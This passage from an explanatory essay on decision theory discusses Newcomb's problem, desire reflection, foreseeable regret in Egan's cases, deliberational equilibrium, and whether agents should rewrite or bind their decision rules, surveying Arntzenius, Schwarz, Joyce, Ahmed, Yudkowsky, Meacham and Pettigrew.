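If Mary thinks she is equally likely to take box A alone or both boxes, her credence that A is full is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| | A alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value today | 9 | 2 |
| Value after seeing an empty box A | 0 | 1 |
| Value after seeing a full box A | 10 | 11 |
| Average of the two later values | 5 | 6 |

Mary's credence that the box is full satisfies Reflection. It is 0.5 today, and after she looks it is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Her credence that she gets $11, *given that she takes both*, does not satisfy Reflection. It is 0.1 today, but after she looks it is also equally likely to be 1 or 0, so its expected later value is 0.5.

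The gap comes from the weights. If I stands for the possible pieces of information, then:

- present conditional credence = Σ P(I | act) × P(outcome | act and I)
- expected later conditional credence = Σ P(I) × P(outcome | act and I)

The two sums are equal if the act is no evidence about which piece of information will arrive. In Newcomb's problem the act is strong evidence, so the sums differ.

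Causal decision theory uses only unconditional credences in the situations. With even credence in a full and an empty box, its values today are 5 and 6, the same as the averages in the last row. They match because each situation, together with an act, fixes the payoff, so new information can change Mary's credence in a situation but not what an act is worth in it.

The causal situations must therefore be described in enough detail. If Mary recognized only one situation, "there are two boxes in front of me", the causal formula would reduce to the evidential one and give 9 and 2 again. Arntzenius concludes that anyone who accepts Weak Desire Reflection has a reason to describe causal situations finely. In a world with real chance, the situation and the act might not settle the outcome, but it can be enough that they settle its chance. Causal decision theory then satisfies Weak Desire Reflection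 for information about the world before the act, provided that this information can't improve on the known chances.

A description of the possible situations can be detailed enough to fix the payoffs and still lead to bad choices. Harry is 90 per cent confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. He must either bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or bet on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. If his situations are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of $0.70 and the Red Sox bet −$0.70. If they are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in each, so it would seem that he should take it whatever his credences. Anyone who used the second description would lose an average of 70 cents a game.

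Arntzenius's diagnosis is that whether Harry wins is correlated with which bet he makes. But Arntzenius can't forbid all correlated situations, because he uses the contents of box A, which are correlated with Mary's choice. He asks only that the agent avoid such correlations in normal circumstances. So satisfying Weak Desire Reflection doesn't show that an agent has calculated sensibly, and the exception for Newcomb's problem needs its own justification.

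### A ticket worth buying

In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz replies that violating Arntzenius's principle can be rational. In his example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01 per cent chance of winning the same prize. Buying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy.

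Later, after forgetting whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she has won. Either way, she would rather not have bought one, because she would then have $1,000 instead of $999 if she has won, and would have saved a dollar if she has lost. Buying was still right, even though she knew in advance that she would have this preference whether she won or lost.

Schwarz traces the problem to the form of the principle. Van Fraassen's Reflection is about conditional credences, and a principle for desires with the same form would be:

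Des_now(X | Des_later(X) = x) = x

Arntzenius instead equates present desirability with *expected* later desirability. The conditional form implies the expected-value form for credences, but not for evidential desirabilities, because the weights differ.

Both Marys satisfy the conditional form. The desirability of not buying will be $1,000 exactly when Mary has won, and not buying *and winning* is already worth $1,000 to her today. The same holds in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes will be worth 11 exactly when box A is full, and taking both when box A is full is already worth 11. Schwarz shows that this form follows from Reflection when the agent will change its mind only in response to evidence. But the form is little help to Mary, since she doesn't know which later desirability to condition on.

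The buyer's regret is evidential. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz distinguishes causal from evidential preference and regards both as useful. Once Mary knows that she has won, learning that she hadn't bought a ticket would be slightly better news. That doesn't mean not buying would have had better effects, since the ticket is almost certainly why she won.

We can check this by calculating the later values causally. Suppose that, before she hears the result, she thinks she is equally likely to have bought a ticket or not, and that the error is independent of the draw. After a win, buying was worth about $999 to her and not buying about 30 cents. After a loss, the figures are about $332 and 3 cents, because she may have lost only because she had no ticket. In both cases she prefers having bought one, and averaging over wins and losses gives the original $499 and 10 cents.

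So the lottery is a counterexample to the expected-value form of the principle when value means news value, but not when it means causal value. The lottery also weakens Arntzenius's case against evidential decision theory, because the theory recommends the right choice here even though it violates the principle.

### Which information should count

A natural repair is to limit the principle to information about things the act can't affect. The principle then no longer covers the lottery, since whether Mary wins depends partly on whether she buys a ticket, but it still covers Newcomb's problem, since the contents of box A don't depend on what she types. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* uses a principle of this kind. If E is causally independent of the choice, and two options are equally rational supposing that E is false, then one is at least as rational as the other if and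 only if it is at least as rational supposing that E is true. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle.

The causal repair works, but a follower of evidential decision theory can propose another, which limits the principle to information for which the act is no *evidence*. This also excludes the lottery, since buying a ticket makes a win more likely. It excludes Newcomb's problem too, and the two weighted sums then always agree, so evidential decision theory never violates the principle. Both repairs handle the lottery equally well, so to prefer the causal one we need a reason to hold fixed what the act can't affect even when the act is evidence about it, and whether we should do that is the point in dispute.

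Limiting the principle by time instead of causation, so that it counts only what the agent could learn before acting, would not solve the original problem. The lottery draw takes place after the purchase, while box A is full or empty beforehand. But a trustworthy forecaster could tell Mary before she buys whether she will win, and the limited principle would still count this information.

Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, uses a case like this against the friend argument. You can buy armour for tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. Armour would greatly improve your chance of survival. A time-traveller offers to tell you whether you will survive. Armour is a waste of money if you will die, and you don't need it if you will survive. Ahmed concludes that you should refuse the armour whatever you hear, although you should buy it if you hear nothing.

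Schwarz doesn't accept what Ahmed recommends after the report. If you hear that you will die and decide against armour, you should expect to die in an attack that armour would probably have stopped, so your decision looks like a mistake. If you decide to buy it, you should expect to die wearing it, so the money looks wasted. You therefore can't settle on either decision. If you hear that you will survive and you don't mind injuries, you could settle on either, so you don't know today that you would prefer the drink. Schwarz expects people to disagree about this case as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case it supports neither side.

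He still defends the principle, for what he calls choiceworthiness, that if you would prefer one option to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it now. One of his reasons is that an agent who violates this principle can make plans it won't carry out. For example, if Mary could change her choice for 50 cents after seeing the boxes, she would want to take A alone and not switch, but she would switch once she had looked.

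Schwarz also cites Spencer and Wells (2019), who argue that you should prefer an option you know to be best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem, that option is taking both boxes. But an agent that knew all the facts would know what it was going to do, and its credences conditional on doing anything else might be undefined. Ahmed denies that there is an objectively best option.

The friend argument therefore doesn't give neutral support to the causal limit. A friend who knew whether Mary would win the lottery, but compared only news values, would tell her not to buy a ticket, and Mary would be foolish to agree in advance to follow that advice. We trust the friend who has looked into box A because we assume her advice is about effects. Weak Desire Reflection with the causal limit is plausible to someone who already thinks choices should be judged by their effects, and it shows others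 what they would have to give up.

### The psychopath button

Causal decision theory can also lead to foreseen regret. In Andy Egan's 2007 case, Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like that, unless he is one himself. Arntzenius gives him a utility of 10 for pressing if he isn't a psychopath, −100 for pressing if he is, and 0 for doing nothing. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on his pressing the button and 0 conditional on his not pressing it.

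Pushing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so its causal value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But Johnny's decision to push is evidence that he is a psychopath. It raises his credence that he is one to 0.9, and the value of pushing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he decides not to push, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pushing is worth 10, so he will regret either decision as soon as he makes it.

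| Credence that he will push | Credence that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 8.9 |
| 0.050 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 0.101 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.450 | −39.5 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −89 |

By the evidential calculation, pushing is worth −89 from the start, so Johnny should not push the button. He won't regret this choice once he makes it, as long as his conditional credences stay fixed while he deliberates.

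Arntzenius concludes that causal decision theory needs an addition, which he calls *deliberational decision theory* and bases largely on work by Skyrms. Johnny shouldn't leap from "pushing is better" to certainty that he will push. He should become slightly more confident that he will, adjust his credence that he is a psychopath, and calculate again. He reaches an equilibrium when pushing is worth exactly as much as not pushing. That requires a credence of 1/11 in being a psychopath, and so a credence of 10/99, about 0.10, in pushing. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pushing would still be worth 1.)

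If there are finitely many acts and situations and the rule for adjusting credences is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. If there are several, Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent will be in one with the highest utility. On the reading he tentatively prefers, decision theory evaluates the credences an agent has about its own acts at the end of deliberation, which he admits is odd. The result is not an instruction to push with a probability of 10 per cent, because people rarely have a chance device to hand and using one would be a different choice.

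Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, also thinks Johnny should end up undecided. He points out that if pushing were the rational choice, a rational agent that knew it was rational would expect to push and would already suspect itself, so it couldn't start from these credences. On this view, causal decision theory never recommended pushing.

Ahmed argues that pushing the button must be better than doing nothing. His argument adds a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but pushing it isn't evidence of psychopathy. Pushing the second button is better than doing nothing, and pushing the first is better still because it saves the fee. Schwarz replies that the value of pushing the first button depends on the other options. If the choice is between the two buttons, the agent will become confident that it will push the first and that it is a psychopath, so it will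 expect a disaster whichever it pushes. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent will reach an equilibrium at which pushing is worth 0. The two comparisons use different credences, so they can't be combined into one ranking.

Ahmed also asks how Johnny could be 90 per cent confident that he won't push while he is indifferent between the options. Schwarz compares Johnny to someone choosing between two equally good haystacks, who can decide to take one and then be confident of taking it without thinking it better. The comparison is imperfect, because Johnny can't decide on either option without making the other look better.

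### Choosing what one will regret

The equilibrium removes the conflict from Johnny's deliberation but not the regret that follows. Whether he pushes or not, he will wish he had done the opposite.

This doesn't violate Weak Desire Reflection. At the outset, Johnny's credence that he will push is 1/90. The value of pushing will later be −89 if he decides to push and 10 if he doesn't, so its expected later value is 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9, the same as its value at the outset. But pushing will later look good exactly when he has decided against it. He can therefore be certain that he will regret his choice, whichever it is, even though he doesn't expect either option's value to fall. So Arntzenius's broader maxim against foreseeable regret is stronger than the principle he uses against evidential decision theory.

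In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) keeps the principle and rejects the maxim. He discusses another of Egan's cases, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. The utilities are 10 for killing him, −30 for shooting and missing, and 0 for not shooting. One person in five has a brain lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent shoot, and they always miss. Of those who don't, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. At first you think you are 20 per cent likely to have the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, but two thirds of those who shoot have it.

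Joyce denies that causal decision theory tells you to shoot straight away. A blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she already holds may have calculated her odds correctly, but she has ignored free information. You would make the same mistake by shooting straight away, because the fact that shooting looks better is evidence that you will shoot, and so evidence that you have the lesion. Joyce holds that you should act on your credences only when they reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. In this case, they reflect it only when your credence in the lesion is 0.25, at which point both options are worth 0 and you may do either.

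He distinguishes two ways in which foreseen regret might count:

- You may not choose an option if you know that you will be better informed later and will then think another option better.
- You may not choose an option if what you know about your later regrets lowers its expected value *now* below that of another option.

Joyce accepts only the second rule. If an expert says that you will regret eating an extremely hot chilli, you learn something about the chilli, and eating it immediately becomes less attractive. At the despot equilibrium, your calculation already includes the knowledge that you will regret shooting and that you will regret not shooting, so treating your regret about shooting as a further reason against it would count that regret twice.

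According to Joyce, regret is *warranted* if it would survive learning all the relevant facts about the world. At equilibrium, you think regret about shooting is 25 per cent likely to be warranted and regret about not shooting 75 per cent likely. The respective losses are 30 and 10, so the expected losses are equal (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10).

Joyce also says that you don't fully trust the beliefs your later regret will rest on. This is misleading, because a successor that knows it has shot has more evidence than you and has read it correctly. If you learned now that you were going to shoot, you should agree with the successor. His better point is that you can't have this evidence until you have made an irrevocable choice. If the choice is revocable, each attempt to settle on an option will push you back towards equilibrium.

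An example from Anil Gupta, which Joyce takes from Egan's article, is a counterexample to even a milder rule requiring an agent to prefer options it wouldn't regret. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or refrain. People inclined towards either cigars or cigarettes would be slightly better off smoking the other and much worse off with nothing. Only people inclined to refrain do best by following their inclination. An agent with a strong urge to smoke would be foolish to refrain merely because that is the one choice it wouldn't regret.

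Leaving the choice to chance doesn't obviously help either. In slides for the 2009 talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce considers a device that shoots with some fixed probability. If using the device tells you nothing about the lesion, its expected value lies between those of shooting and not shooting, unless those two are equal. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) argues that Arntzenius's solution relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

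The talk also shows that the equilibrium may not determine how strongly you should lean towards each act. In its version of the despot case, shooting and missing has utility −10 instead of −30, 30 per cent of people have the lesion, and 70 per cent of those with the lesion shoot. You reach equilibrium when your credence in the lesion is 0.5. If deliberation doesn't change your credence in the lesion given each act, your credence in shooting will be 0.6. If it instead doesn't change your credences in shooting given the lesion and given no lesion, your credence in shooting will be 0.4. Joyce leaned towards the second method but had no principled argument against the first.

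Arntzenius and Joyce agree that deliberation should end in equilibrium. Arntzenius treats this as an amendment that spares the agent regret. Joyce derives it from the requirement to use all the available evidence, and he allows the agent to choose an act it will regret. Joyce seems to be right about regret, since an agent in equilibrium must still act, and every available act would lead to regret.

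Egan thought that refraining was the only rational choice, and many people share that intuition. Joyce suspects that it partly reflects a preference for the status quo. If the despot is on his way to murder ten people, so that refraining also has an obvious bad result, some people are less comfortable with it even when the differences in utility stay the same. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against causal decision theory. *Egan and Agents* treats them as half of a dilemma in which causal and evidential decision theory both face counterexamples, and proposes a revised evidential theory. When a test shows that the usual calculation would mislead the agent, the revised theory replaces the agent's conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal for every act.

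Joyce's view is hardest to accept when the correlation is very strong. Suppose that, at equilibrium, 99.9 per cent of people with the lesion would shoot, but only 0.1 per cent of people without it would. Given a credence of 0.25 that you have the lesion, you should be about 99.7 per cent sure that you will miss if you shoot. Joyce still permits shooting, because people who refrain almost always pass up a shot that would have hit. Someone who can't accept this has a reason to doubt causal decision theory, but not to adopt a rule against foreseen regret, because by the causal calculation they would also regret refraining.

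## Rewriting the rule by which one chooses

Mary's choice came too late to affect what was in box A. An agent that can change its decision rule before the prediction could still affect the contents, so even a follower of causal decision theory may then want to become someone who takes one box.

### The noon scan

Suppose an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box will hold either $1,000,000 or nothing. At noon a machine scans the agent and predicts, with 99 per cent reliability, whether the agent will take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The machine puts the million in the closed box only if it predicts one-boxing. The agent chooses at 1 pm and cares only about the money.

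- An agent that will one-box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- An agent that will two-box can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

If the agent rewrites its decision rule at 11 am, the rewrite will affect what the machine detects, so a causal agent counts the whole difference of $979,000 in favour of becoming a one-boxer. By 12:30 the closed box is already either full or empty, so the same rewrite would only make the successor leave $1,000 behind, and the causal agent would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

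| When the agent can rewrite its rule | Causal value of becoming a one-boxer | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 am, before the scan | +$979,000 | +$979,000 |
| 12:30 pm, after the scan | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| After looking into the closed box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the first row. Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, calls it uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction is made.

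A rewrite helps only if the agent's rule affects the thing it wants to change. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) contrasts Newcomb's problem with a case in which a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses, with or without the gene. Choosing to chew is evidence of having the gene, just as two-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is empty. But a causal agent has no reason to commit itself in advance to avoiding gum, because the commitment wouldn't remove the gene. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the two problems differ in structure, although causal theorists usually treat them alike.

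At 11 am, the causal agent leaves its choice to a successor whose reasoning it rejects. It still thinks taking both boxes at 1 pm will be better by $1,000. It wants a one-boxing successor because of what the machine will do when it finds one. In the case of the geologist's report, by contrast, the agent left the choice to its successor because the successor would choose better.

### The rule a causal agent would write

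Suppose the agent also has a second pair of boxes to open at 1 pm, which the machine filled yesterday after an earlier scan. If the agent rewrites itself at 11 am to one-box every time, it gains $979,000 on today's boxes but gives up $1,000 on yesterday's. It would do better to adopt a rule to one-box if the prediction draws on a scan made after 11 am today and two-box otherwise. Yudkowsky has described the causal agent's rewritten rule in much the same terms.

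The rewritten agent's choice depends on when the predictor got its information, not on when it fills the box. If the machine fills another pair of boxes tonight using only yesterday's scan, the agent will two-box on those too, because the rewrite came too late to change what the scan recorded.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar case in which two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose you can edit one program after the copy exists. Under causal decision theory, you should make it defect, since the edit won't affect the other program. If you could make the edit before the copying, it would change both programs, so you would want them to cooperate.

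Critics of causal theory regard the date as a sign that the original rule is flawed. Two agents with the same credences, utilities and boxes might choose differently at 1 pm because one got write access to its code at 11 am and the other at 12:30. The rewrite only lets the self with write access decide how the agent will choose, and the conflict between what the agent wants before a scan and what it wants afterwards remains. The rewritten agent still expects only $11,000 from any boxes filled on the basis of an older scan.

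Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), where they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They argue that a theory that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible is a weak candidate for the theory of rational choice, though it may deserve credit for revealing its flaws.

A causal theorist can reply that the date isn't arbitrary, because it marks the limit of what the rewrite can affect. An agent that ignored the date would give up $1,000 on boxes that had already been filled by then, and would gain nothing in return.

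### Rewards for having a rule

Causal theorists also deny that a reward for having a rule shows that the rule is rational. As Yudkowsky states their view, the predictor offers a large bribe to give up one's rationality, much as a superintelligence might reward people for believing that the sky is green. It might be sensible to make yourself believe this for a million dollars, but the sky would still be blue, and you would have no reason to defer today to the belief you were about to acquire.

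The comparison is imperfect. Someone who pays you to believe that the sky is green is paying for what you believe, while the machine pays anyone who will one-box, whatever rule leads them to it. A rule can be excused for doing badly if it does so only when somebody rewards or punishes the rule itself. That excuse doesn't cover causal theory in the noon case, where the reward depends on what the agent will do. But a weaker version of the point about the sky still holds. The agent gets the million for being disposed, at noon, to one-box, and it doesn't follow that one-boxing at 1 pm is rational, since by then the act brings in nothing and costs $1,000.

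Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, argues that people could have reason to wish they didn't hold a correct principle, whatever it is, because a madman might torture everyone who holds it. So he doesn't think it's a strong objection to two-boxing that people who expect to face Newcomb's problem may wish they had different principles.

He then argues that one-boxing principles have an instability of their own. Suppose you know you have a one-boxer's character. You can infer that the machine has predicted one-boxing, so there is almost certainly money in both boxes, and you should take both. You may expect to take only one, but people often expect to act irrationally. A two-boxer doesn't have this problem. If they learn that they are a two-boxer, they should conclude that the closed box is probably empty, and they still do best by taking both.

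Pruss thinks none of this should be controversial, but it depends on what the machine can detect. If the machine reads only your character, your credence in a full box is 0.99 whatever you go on to do. Taking both boxes is then worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000, so evidential theory also recommends taking both. If the machine would also have foreseen a last-minute departure from character, with the same 99 per cent reliability, taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. The evidential values are then $11,000 for taking both and $990,000 for one-boxing, as before. So evidential theory is unstable in Pruss's sense only if the machine misses such departures.

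Pruss acknowledges that some people would one-box even if both boxes were transparent. By their own standard, knowing that the closed box is full gives them no reason to take both. Calling them irrational doesn't show that their rule is unstable, because they and Pruss disagree about whether one should take both boxes in that situation.

### Rules that recommend themselves

Skyrms proposed a more general test in 1982. Choosing which decision rule to use for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a rule to that choice. If the rule selects itself, it is *self-recommending*.

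*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a precise test for whether a rule recommends itself. A comprehensive strategy specifies what to do in every decision problem one might face. A rule is self-recommending, relative to an agent's credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those that the rule ranks best. Meacham applies the test only to agents that expect to conditionalize, to keep their utilities and to go on following the rule. Without these restrictions, even a good rule could fail. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed heads, but will forget this before it can bet, would rather have a successor that always bets on heads than one that applies the agent's own rule without that knowledge.

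Evidential and causal theory each fail the test in some cases. Evidential theory fails if the boxes are transparent, since its followers then take both and usually get only $1,000. Before the scan, it therefore ranks always one-boxing above the strategy its followers will carry out. Causal theory fails at 11 am in the noon case, when it implies that the agent should become a one-boxer.

In Meacham's example against causal theory, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule that stopped after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1.

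Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such cases are no objection to a decision theory, because Eve does badly only if she cannot *bind* herself, that is, commit herself irrevocably to a course of action. Meacham shows that both theories would pass the test on this principle, but he thinks we should reject the principle. The principle also wouldn't answer every complaint against causal theory. If the machine made its prediction before the agent existed, the agent never had a chance to get the box filled by binding itself to one-box.

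Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a rule can't be correct if it fails the test by forbidding its own use. If a correct rule did this, using the correct account of rational choice would be irrational, which he considers absurd. Passing the test proves much less, since a rule that permits everything also permits itself.

Pettigrew shows that an agent who maximizes expected utility won't expect any other rule to do better on average, provided the agent's choices have no bearing on the state of the world. For each decision the agent might face, maximizing expected utility selects an option that is best by the agent's present credences. By those credences, no other rule can do better in any single decision, so none can do better on average.

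Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory often fails. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. With the function p², a fair coin toss for 3 or nothing is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers a certain 1. Now suppose the agent has an even chance of facing that choice tomorrow, and will otherwise receive 3 with nothing to decide. Today it can compare two rules for tomorrow:

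- If its successor would take the certain 1, the prospect is worth 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5.
- If its successor would toss the coin, the chance of getting 3 is 3/4, and the prospect is worth 0.75² × 3 = 1.69.

The agent would therefore like its successor to toss the coin, but a successor with the same rule will refuse. Pettigrew considers an agent that has credence 0.3 in one of two states of the world and could face any of a wide range of decisions. If this agent uses p², it would rather use an exponent between 1.2 and 2. By its own standard, it should become somewhat less cautious, though it doesn't prefer to maximize expected utility.

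In some situations, an extremely cautious agent can still have reason, by its own standard, to keep its rule. In a case adapted from a University of Oxford lecture handout, an agent that weights improvements by p³ will receive two offers to bet on an event with probability one half. Each bet wins 2 or loses 1. The agent declines both, even if they are on opposite sides and taking both would guarantee a profit of 1. But suppose the bets are equally likely to be on the same side or on opposite sides, and the agent won't know which until the second offer. By its own standard, always declining is worth 0 and always accepting is worth −0.69. Every mixture of accepting and declining is also worth less than 0. So a rule that makes an agent miss a sure profit in one series of choices may still be the one it would choose for all the choices it might face.

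In 2023 Pettigrew also claimed that nearly all rules for agents with imprecise credences undermine themselves. (Such an agent might hold only that the chance of water is between 0.4 and 0.7.) The published version (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025, *Choosing How to Choose*) withdraws this claim. Popular rules for imprecise credences never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but they often require the agent to coordinate its choices as if it were maximizing expected utility. Picking at random among the options a rule leaves open is often impermissible.

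Pettigrew finds that the worst-case rule from the well example also recommends itself, because no rule can guarantee a better result than the worst decision the agent might face allows. An agent that maximizes expected utility and expects to switch to the worst-case rule therefore can't use self-recommendation to decide whether to defer to its successor, since both rules pass that test.

Pettigrew's positive result doesn't cover the noon scan either, because the contents of the box depend on the agent's rule, and he leaves causal and evidential decision theory to future work. His argument against self-undermining rules is also less convincing in this case. If somebody pays people not to use the correct rule, it may be rational to stop using it even though it is still correct.

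### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A complete rewrite isn't the only way to deal with a successor that will want to depart from one's plan. Suppose the rewrite at 11 am costs $10,000. The agent has two decisions to make, with the scan in between:

- At 11 am, pay for the rewrite or decline it.
- At 1 pm, take one box or both. (A rewritten agent will take one.)

A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. Here that plan is to decline the rewrite and take only one box, which would be worth $990,000. But at 1 pm the agent thinks again, sees that a second box can only add to its winnings, and takes both, as the machine has probably predicted.

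A *sophisticated* agent works backwards from the last decision. It predicts that it will take both boxes if it doesn't rewrite its rule, so it expects $11,000 without the rewrite and $980,000 with it. It therefore pays for the rewrite.

A *resolute* agent adopts the same plan as the naive one and then carries it out because it has adopted it.

| Type of agent | At 11 am | At 1 pm | Expected result |
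|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | declines the rewrite | takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | pays $10,000 | takes one box | $980,000 |
| Resolute | declines the rewrite | takes one box | $990,000 |

The economist Robert Strotz studied the problem in the 1950s for people whose preferences change over time. Peter Hammond later contrasted naive with sophisticated choice, and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

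The resolute agent does best here, but a causal agent can't become resolute through willpower alone. According to Meacham, being able to bind oneself could mean either having extra options, such as a rewrite, or having the willpower to carry out any plan one makes. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always acts as its decision theory requires. At 1 pm causal theory requires taking both boxes, so an agent that carries out a plan to take one is no longer following the theory. Resolute choice is therefore a different decision rule, and the agent still faces its original question of whether to adopt it.

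### Plans that an agent can choose but not carry out

Schwarz asks when a causal agent's plans will agree with its later choices. He calls a plan *choosable* if it would be a rational choice for someone who could settle all the steps at once, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally take each step when it comes. One might expect every choosable plan to be implementable if the agent's basic desires stay the same and it receives no new information along the way.

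Schwarz's counterexample extends a case of Ahmed's, which Schwarz first discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The open box is now empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent may one-box, two-box or let a fair coin decide. The predictor can foresee the agent's choice but not the result of a toss. Before opening the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong, while a bet that it was mistaken wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

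| Plan | If the predictor expected one-boxing | If the predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on error | $125 on average | $25 on average |

If the agent could choose a whole plan, only the plan to toss the coin would be stable. For instance, an agent that settled on one-boxing and betting on accuracy would be confident that the predictor expected one-boxing. It would then prefer to two-box and bet on error, for $175. Settling on that plan would make it confident that the predictor expected two-boxing, in which case one-boxing and betting on error is better. An agent that tosses the coin thinks the two predictions are equally likely. It expects $75 and can't improve on this.

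Now suppose the agent makes the two choices separately. It knows that it will bet on accuracy after any definite choice of boxes, because the predictor is reliable. If it decides to one-box, it expects $125 from doing so and only $25 from two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore stable. Schwarz's version of causal theory recommends it as the best of the stable options, so the agent won't carry out the only plan it could rationally have chosen.

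The agent also does better without control over both choices, getting $125 instead of $75. Schwarz explains in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that such control lets the agent make the most of whatever is in the box but makes it likely that the box contains less. An agent offered the power to bind its successor should therefore refuse it in this case.

Schwarz denies that the agent will regret one-boxing, even though it could have had $175 by taking both boxes and betting on error. If it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet on accuracy and got $25. A successor can wish that both choices had been different without wishing that either one alone had been.

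A commenter on the second post describes a case in which binding would help. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C or C for A. A reliable predictor has already left empty the box it expects the agent to end up with, put $100 in the next one and put a demand for $100 in the one after that. If the agent keeps its first box, it will probably get nothing. But once it has picked, exchanging looks $40 better than keeping, however likely it thinks it is to exchange, so it pays and will probably lose $60. It would gladly give up the chance to exchange. A causal agent therefore can't adopt a general policy of binding its successors, and has to work out in each case what others would expect of it if it could bind them.

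### Whether the successor should keep a commitment

If binding works perfectly, the successor has nothing to decide. Schwarz describes it as an automaton that carries out the earlier plan. The successor has a choice only when binding is incomplete. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 11 am and passes the scan as a one-boxer, but an unforeseen fault restores its old causal rule at 12:30. The successor is almost sure that the closed box is full. Should it still leave the $1,000?

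The successor may have an ordinary causal reason to keep the commitment if it expects more scans and a later machine might detect what it did. Breaking the commitment gains $1,000, but losing a later prediction of one-boxing would cost $979,000. The successor should therefore keep the commitment if breaking it has more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing that prediction.

If there will be no more scans, causal theory gives the agent no reason to keep its predecessor's commitment. The blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that the reason is separate from decision theory and is something like cooperating with one's past self. Causal theory could then be right about which act has the best effects, and the agent might still owe it to its predecessor to choose a different one.

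It is hard to see what the predecessor would be owed in this case. It wanted money, and at 11 am it would have most liked the closed box to be full and its successor to take both boxes. It wanted the successor to one-box only because the machine would otherwise have left the closed box empty. An unforeseeable fault followed by a broken commitment is worth an extra $1,000 by the predecessor's own utilities.

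The better argument for keeping the commitment is that a good scan will recognise an agent whose general policy is to break its commitments whenever it can. The same is true of dealings between people. In a game that Yudkowsky takes from McClennen, Row moves first and Column replies. If Row trusts Column and Column cooperates, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts Column and Column doesn't cooperate, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. If Row plays safe and Column makes its best reply, they get 2 each. Column would like to promise to cooperate and then break the promise. But if Row can tell what Column will do, Column can't get 4. It will get 3 if it would keep the promise and 2 if it wouldn't.

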